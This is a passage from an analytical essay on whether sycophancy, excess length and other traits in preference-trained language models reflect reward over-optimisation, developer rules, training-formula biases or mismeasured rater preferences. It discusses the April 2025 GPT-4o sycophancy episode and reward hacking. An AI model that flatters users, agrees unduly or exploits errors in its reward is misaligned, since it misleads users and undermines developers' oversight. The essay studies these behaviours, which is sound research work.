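An automated judge, GPT-5.4, scored the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking by 0.63 and the specificity of replies by 0.46. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for example by claiming to have had similar experiences.

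With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy, 1.11 points higher for relationship-seeking and 4.88 points higher for specificity. Multiplying these figures by the size of each trait's increase suggests that, of the tuned models' roughly seven-point rating advantage over the untuned systems, the extra sycophancy added about one point and the extra specificity about two.

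The sycophancy was excessive by definition, because the judge counted only unwarranted flattery and undue agreement. Tuning on human choices also increased it. But participants tended to rate more sycophantic conversations higher, so there is no sign that tuning had pushed sycophancy past the level they liked most. The same is true of length. The experiment therefore supports the claims of excess and selection, but not the claim of over-optimisation.

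Heavier tuning might have produced a different result. Kirk and colleagues tested each tuned model at only one stage of training, and their regression, like the earlier one for PRISM, can't locate a peak. The tuned models also learned only from choices between short replies, which makes the kind of error that Gao and colleagues describe possible.

Repeating the experiment at many levels of tuning would be expensive, but using simulated participants would cost less. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant. These simulated participants ranked the four systems in the same order as people did, and favoured length and sycophancy about as strongly. But when they held their own conversations, they picked the real participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They also valued relationship-seeking less than people did. Simulated raters might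 detect a large fall in average approval, but they could misjudge the level at which approval of a trait like relationship-seeking peaks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of one commercial model seem to have turned against it within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and the company first changed the model's standing instructions and then withdrew the update. It explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, in *Expanding on sycophancy*.

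OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, which compared the responses of users given the update with those of users who had the old version, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before deployment. The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was giving the other test results more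 weight than these impressions.

The update may have flattered users more than they liked. Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". This describes an immediate irritation rather than a harm that users would notice only later. Users could have disliked the flattery despite the good A/B results, because they were comparing whole models. Altman added that the new personality had some very good parts, which could have outweighed that dislike.

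OpenAI's own explanation suggests that users' immediate approval conflicted with their later judgement. A user may enjoy each compliment but tire of them after a week, or come to distrust a model that praises every plan. If OpenAI trained the model on ratings of single replies, the model could have accurately matched what people liked in the moment. The fault would then lie in the choice of what to measure, and the model need not have been optimised past the point where raters liked its replies most.

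Different users may also have wanted different things. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a small minority could have produced many complaints while most people were satisfied. OpenAI found that saved memories about a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, so some users may have seen more of it than others.

Of these three explanations, the conflict over time seems the best, since it accounts for both the favourable tests and OpenAI's diagnosis. But the evidence is thin, because OpenAI didn't report in its accounts how sycophantic the old and new versions were on any scale, or whether the people who liked the update in testing later changed their minds. To distinguish the explanations, OpenAI would have had to ask the same users to rate replies with different amounts of flattery on their first day with the update and again some weeks later.

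### Following one trait along the whole path

None of these studies tracks both a single trait and the level of that trait raters like most, from light to heavy optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues came closest to tracing human approval, but they adjusted for length only in their main models. PRISM-X measured both traits and approval, but at one level of tuning.

Both measurements are necessary because overall approval may not peak at the level raters prefer for any one trait. Suppose raters prefer answers of 260 words when the content is the same, and a model's answers become longer and more accurate as training continues. Approval might keep rising until the answers average 300 words, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra length. The model would then have passed the preferred length before approval began to fall. If approval instead began to fall when the answers averaged only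 220 words, some other trait would be responsible, since raters would still have preferred longer answers.

To tell these cases apart, researchers could save copies of a model at several stages of training and have people compare each with the original. At each stage, they would also need versions of each answer that differ only in length, to find the length raters prefer for the content the model now produces. Stiennon and colleagues' approach to comparing models would supply the first set of judgements. The second set would be harder to collect, because an editor would have to change the length of each answer without changing its content.

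## What else could carry a trait past the level raters prefer?

A trait can exceed the level raters prefer without over-optimisation if something other than a faulty score raised it, or if researchers measured the preferred level on the wrong people or in the wrong way. The model that began with 320-word answers and needed more optimisation was one such case. Other explanations are harder to recognise.

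### Habits from earlier training

A language model learns to write from web pages, books and example answers before raters judge its output. If that text contains more of a trait than raters like, the model starts above the level they prefer and may stay there.

Reasoning models, for instance, often stop to question their own working. DeepSeek trained one such model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without example answers. The habit was already present in the model DeepSeek started from, although many people thought this training had produced it. When Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave that starting model 500 maths questions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, it wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero made such remarks more often, but answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

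Training had therefore amplified a habit it did not create. Suppose readers like at most one such remark per answer, and the model makes two before reinforcement learning and five afterwards. The inherited habit alone would have exceeded what readers like, but reinforcement learning caused most of the excess. To separate the two causes, researchers need to measure the trait before and after each training stage. A purely inherited habit is present at the start and does not grow with optimisation pressure.

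A model may reflect raters' choices even before its own preference training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered questions like a chat assistant before any such training, and Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had included questions and answers in the original training text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA added example answers written by other models to its model's original training text, and produced 2.1 trillion tokens by having another Alibaba model rephrase web pages. Habits that those models had learned from preference training could pass to NVIDIA's model before anyone rated it.

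### Does DPO favour length by its arithmetic?

Some training methods may lengthen answers even when the preference data barely favours length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a small open model on two sets of human preference data. The preferred responses averaged 80 tokens against 76 for the rejected ones in HH-RLHF, and 38 against 35 in a set of Reddit summaries. The trained models' answers were about twice as long.

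On HH-RLHF, most of this growth came in the first tenth of the first pass through the data. GPT-4's approval peaked at about the same point, while length and divergence from the starting model kept rising. A version with a length penalty improved steadily and finished with higher approval and answers almost half as long.

Park and colleagues attribute the extra length to errors in DPO's implicit score when it is applied to unfamiliar responses, which would make this a case of over-optimisation. The score had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the training data, but length explained 30 to 46% of the score's variation on the trained model's own answers.

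Part of that correlation may come from how the score is calculated. The implicit score is proportional to log(p(y)/p₀(y)), the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become. This logarithm is a sum over the response's tokens, so it can grow with length. Suppose training changed only the model's tone, and each token it writes is now about 1% more probable. The sum is about 1 for a 100-token answer and about 4 for a 400-token answer. Length would then predict the score even though training had not favoured longer answers.

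Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO's sum over a response's tokens distorts training. Extra tokens inflate the preferred response's score and give the pair more influence when that response is longer than the rejected one, while training underrates it when it is shorter. They offer this as a second cause of long answers, alongside biased labels.

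Their argument is incomplete. DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its scores grows, which works against the effect they describe. The sum is also exactly what the reweighting formula requires, so a model that reached DPO's ideal solution would have no length bias from this source. Any such bias must come from how real training approaches that solution.

Changing the calculation shortens answers. Lu and colleagues compared equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens from the two responses and report much less verbosity. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance and answers 10 to 40% shorter with a different correction. These results show that the raters' choices alone do not determine length. They are weaker evidence about what made the answers long, because Park and colleagues' length penalty also worked, and a penalty can shorten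 answers whatever the cause.

A better test would be to collect human choices between answers as long as those the trained model now writes, and train again with those choices included. If the model's answers became shorter, errors in the score at those lengths were probably responsible. If their length barely changed, the training method would be the more likely cause.

### Dividing by the length of a response

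Reinforcement learning can introduce a length bias when it turns a response's score into changes to the model, although Lu and colleagues considered the problem unique to DPO because ordinary RLHF gives each response a single score.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, draws several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of a response is

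advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each response, so each token receives a weight proportional to

advantage / length of the response.

In a hypothetical group of four answers, two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and two are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

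| Answer | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

Training discourages each token of the short wrong answer four times as strongly as each token of the long one, so the model can drift towards long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the bias favours the short one instead. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) states that, as a result, GRPO tends to shorten responses if it learns only from correct ones and to lengthen them if it learns only from wrong ones.

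Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which divides by neither the length nor the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths questions, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Responses grew longer under both ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward improved. When the improvement slowed, responses kept growing under ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On later tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than ordinary GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

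This is good evidence that length can rise without a reward that favours it. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because the researchers removed both divisions together.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same data with the same reward, and changed only the formula for updating it. GRPO lengthened the responses, while a related method, GSPO, shortened them.

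GSPO also divides by length, but it discards updates that would change the model too much. In practice, this removes more of the updates from low-scoring responses than from high-scoring ones. High-scoring responses then dominate the remaining updates, and among those the division favours shorter ones. When the researchers cancelled the division, GSPO's responses grew longer. Whether dividing by length lengthens or shortens answers therefore depends on the rest of the method.

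The effect may also be small at first. Liu, Yin and colleagues note that the pulls from correct and wrong answers roughly balance in a single GRPO step. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that such distortions can accumulate over training, and attributes them to the averaging rules rather than to rewards for correct answers.

These experiments involved no human raters, but the bias could occur in preference training too. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five public implementations of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, and found that all five divided by response length, which PPO's formula does not call for. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from the first stage of training, where every block of text has the same length, so the division does no harm. In preference training, responses that the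 reward model scores below average would take the place of wrong answers.

The scores of the longest responses can help identify the cause of extra length. If a reward model overvalues length, the longest responses to a prompt should tend to score well. If GRPO's averaging is responsible, the extra length should appear mostly in low-scoring responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO. This fits the averaging explanation, though models may also write more when a problem is hard for them. Retraining with the same reward but a different averaging formula would be more conclusive.

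This rival explanation mainly concerns length. It could also account for more lists or caveats, since longer answers can contain more of them, but it does not directly explain flattery or why a particular word appears so often per thousand words.

### Rules set by developers

Developers may want a trait that raters find tiresome. Suppose a company requires every answer about medicines to suggest asking a pharmacist, but raters would rather read the suggestion once in a conversation than five times. If the repetition adds nothing to safety, the model overshoots because it follows the rule as intended. Lambert similarly traced early refusals to developers' guidelines.

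The reward can also include a rule that produces the trait. Liu, Yin and colleagues gave a response 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 points for following a required layout, with a deduction for excessive length. A model trained this way would use the layout almost everywhere, whether or not readers liked it. More training would increase the trait, just as over-optimisation does, so a rise with optimisation pressure would not show whether the rule or over-optimisation was the cause.

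A developers' rule could also push a trait past the level raters prefer, such as a rule that answers about medicines should suggest asking a pharmacist. If that suggestion appears only in answers about medicines, the rule is the likely cause. If it also appears in answers about cooking, a reward model may have learned to reward caveats more broadly than anyone intended. This would be a fault in the reward model's scoring, even though the original rule was deliberate.

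Outsiders often can't check what the rules were. Juzek and Ward complain that the major companies obscure how they collect and use human feedback. The best evidence would come from a company that published its guidelines and showed how the trait changed when it revised them.

### Length that makes the answer right

Readers may dislike text that helps a model reach the correct answer. Under the criterion, this text is not an overshoot, because length needed for accuracy is warranted. But a researcher who judges only how well the finished answer reads could set the warranted level too low and mistake the text for an overshoot.

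Responses grew rapidly longer during NVIDIA's preference training. Most of the increase was in the model's reasoning, which the reward model never received. NVIDIA therefore attributes the increase to extra reasoning improving the final answers, not to reward hacking (exploiting errors in a score).

The company considered much of the extra working redundant, however, because ordinary chat prompts seldom need extensive reasoning. When it rewarded shorter working and shorter answers, verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. At least that much of the length was unnecessary for accuracy, although a preference for long text had not caused most of it.

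The natural test is therefore to make the model write less and see whether accuracy falls. If it does, the length was improving accuracy. If it doesn't, the length was unnecessary, but over-optimisation, the averaging rule or an inherited habit could still have caused it.

### Raters who did not train the model

Whether a trait overshoots also depends on whose preferences are measured, and those people's choices may have had no part in training. If the original raters liked 300-word answers best, a model that writes 280 words has not exceeded the length they prefer, even if a later panel prefers 120.

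Juzek and Ward suspect that this has happened with vocabulary. Most of the published criticism of words like "delve" comes from the Global North, while companies often hire raters in the Global South. Juzek and Ward also recruited participants there, mostly in Africa, but could not reproduce the raters' working conditions.

Some models have no single group of original raters. NVIDIA trained its reward model on HelpSteer3 preference data, votes from Chatbot Arena and artificial examples about safety, so no panel of raters could match all three sources.

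Researchers can check whether a new panel resembles the old one by having it judge some of the original training pairs. If the new raters match the old choices about as often as the original raters agreed with each other, a difference between the panels is unlikely to explain an overshoot. If they match much less often, the trait level they prefer is a poor guide to whether training went wrong.

Tastes may also have changed since training. PRISM participants' stated preferences changed little in two years, which counts against a large general shift, but the reaction against "delve" suggests that a particular word can fall out of favour faster.

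A change in taste can hide an overshoot as well as create one. If words that were already spreading before ChatGPT keep spreading, later readers may accept a frequency that was too high when the developers trained the model. Votes cast around the time of training would therefore be a better standard than new ones, and asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would show how much their taste had changed.

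### How the question changes the choice

The same person may choose differently when asked which answer is more helpful, which they would rather receive, or which they prefer overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends partly on who is asked, what examples they see and what kind of judgement they are told to make.

The instructions given to raters may affect how strongly they prefer agreeable responses. Between users' low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable response grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Because these collections differ in more than their instructions, a better test would have the same raters judge the same pairs under randomly assigned instructions. If a trait exceeds the level raters prefer under only one wording of the instructions, that is weak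 evidence of over-optimisation.

Matching two answers on everything but one trait can itself affect which one raters choose, because they may notice and judge a trait they would have ignored in ordinary use. They might penalise a second paragraph because it obviously repeats the first, and the measured peak would then be too low.

Participants in Juzek and Ward's second experiment disliked abstracts with "nuanced", which may be an example, but the scoring method makes the result harder to interpret. A single "nuanced" adds about 8.3 points to an abstract's score, while the high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points in total. Participants may have disliked one conspicuous word rather than a large number of favoured ones.

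Juzek and Ward did not add unrelated pairs to disguise the study's purpose, because they thought participants would not notice such subtle differences. Researchers could add such pairs, or show each person only one version and compare average ratings between groups. If the preferred level rises when each person sees only one version, the original design exaggerated the overshoot.

### Two groups behind one average

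Suppose half the raters want 100 words, the other half want 400, and the model always writes 250. Whether 250 words is a good compromise depends on how quickly each rater's approval falls as an answer gets further from the length they want.

Half the raters might want 100-word answers and the other half 400-word answers. If a rater's liking falls with the square of the distance from the length they want, average liking has one peak, at 250 words. A model that writes 250-word answers is then at the rater peak, although its answers are 150 words too long for half the raters and 150 words too short for the rest. If liking falls in proportion to the distance, average liking is the same at every length from 100 to 400 words. If liking drops sharply on both sides of the length each rater wants, average liking has two peaks, near 100 and 400 words, and almost no raters like 250-word answers.

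The third case can produce a false overshoot. If 52% of raters belong to the group that wants 100 words, the average rating is slightly higher at 100 words. A researcher who treats that length as the rater peak would then judge a 400-word model to be far past it, even though nearly half the raters like its answers best. That finding would not be evidence of an error in the learned score.

Real raters do differ, though perhaps less neatly. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for longer answers gave length more weight in their ratings, while those who asked for shorter answers showed the reverse pattern.

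These differences were hard to use for predicting choices. Information about individual participants improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11 points. The small gain doesn't show that the groups are unimportant, because each participant had so few conversations.

With enough ratings from each person, researchers could estimate the level each one prefers and report how many people's preferred level a model's answers exceed. A model whose answers are too long for 95% of raters is a much better candidate for over-optimisation than one whose answers are too long for 52%.

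### How much do the rivals weaken the inference?

How strongly an overshoot indicates over-optimisation depends on how often these other causes produce one by comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an over-optimised model overshoots 80% of the time and a model affected only by the other causes overshoots 40% of the time. If an observer initially thinks the two explanations equally likely, seeing an overshoot moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of over-optimisation, a probability of 67%, because an overshoot is twice as likely under that explanation.

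Now suppose the observer also learns that the trait rises with optimisation pressure. If this happens in 90% of over-optimised models and 30% of the others, the odds of over-optimisation triple to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If the observer had first thought the rival explanations four times as likely as over-optimisation, the overshoot would raise the probability of over-optimisation from 20% to only 33%, and the second sign would then raise it to 60%. A researcher who knows that the developers used a method with a length bias, for example, should start with lower odds of over-optimisation.

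Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the signs are independent under each explanation. They probably aren't independent among the rivals, because some rivals produce both signs and others produce neither. Suppose half of the models in the rival group have only inherited habits. These models overshoot 20% of the time, and their trait never rises with pressure. The other half were trained with a method that favours length, so they overshoot 60% of the time, and their trait rises with pressure 60% of the time.

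The averages for the group are still 40% and 30%. If the signs were independent across the whole group, 12% of its models would show both. But the models with the biased method show both 36% of the time, which raises the group's figure to 18%. Over-optimised models show both 72% of the time if the signs are independent for them. The odds that a model showing both signs is over-optimised are therefore 4 to 1, or 80%, instead of 6 to 1.

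Both signs can also appear together because researchers measured the wrong peak. Suppose the original raters liked 200 words best, but a later panel prefers 120. Training on an accurate reward raises the model's average from 100 to 180 words. Researchers who rely on the later panel will see a trait that rises with optimisation pressure and exceeds the peak they measured, although every step moved the model towards what the original raters wanted. A second sign adds more evidence when it doesn't depend on the same assumptions as the first.

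### A reply on behalf of the criterion

A defender of the criterion can answer that researchers can test the rival explanations. They can compare copies of a model from each stage of training to see whether a trait was already high in the original text, arrived with the example answers or grew during preference training. If the trait was well below the level raters prefer until preference training and well above it afterwards, it probably wasn't inherited. This comparison wouldn't rule out a training method that favours length, but researchers can check for that by changing the method's formula while keeping the same reward.

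Some rival explanations also involve selection, but not by raters. A layout bonus selects for a layout, and an automated judge whose criteria reward social harmony selects for agreement. Averaging by length can favour long wrong answers over short wrong ones. If any of these caused an overshoot, an observer who took the trait as a sign of selection would be right that training had favoured it.

The second part of this reply makes a weaker claim than over-optimisation. When a model earns points for a layout and uses it everywhere, the score has worked as its designers intended. The designers would have to change what they reward to fix the problem, and stopping training earlier would only partly help.

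Comparing stages also doesn't correct mistakes about the rater peak, and it requires access that outsiders rarely have. Juzek and Ward point out that many collections of human feedback are not public. Researchers studying a commercial model may therefore be able to show that a trait exceeds what their own raters like, but unable to find out what the original raters chose.
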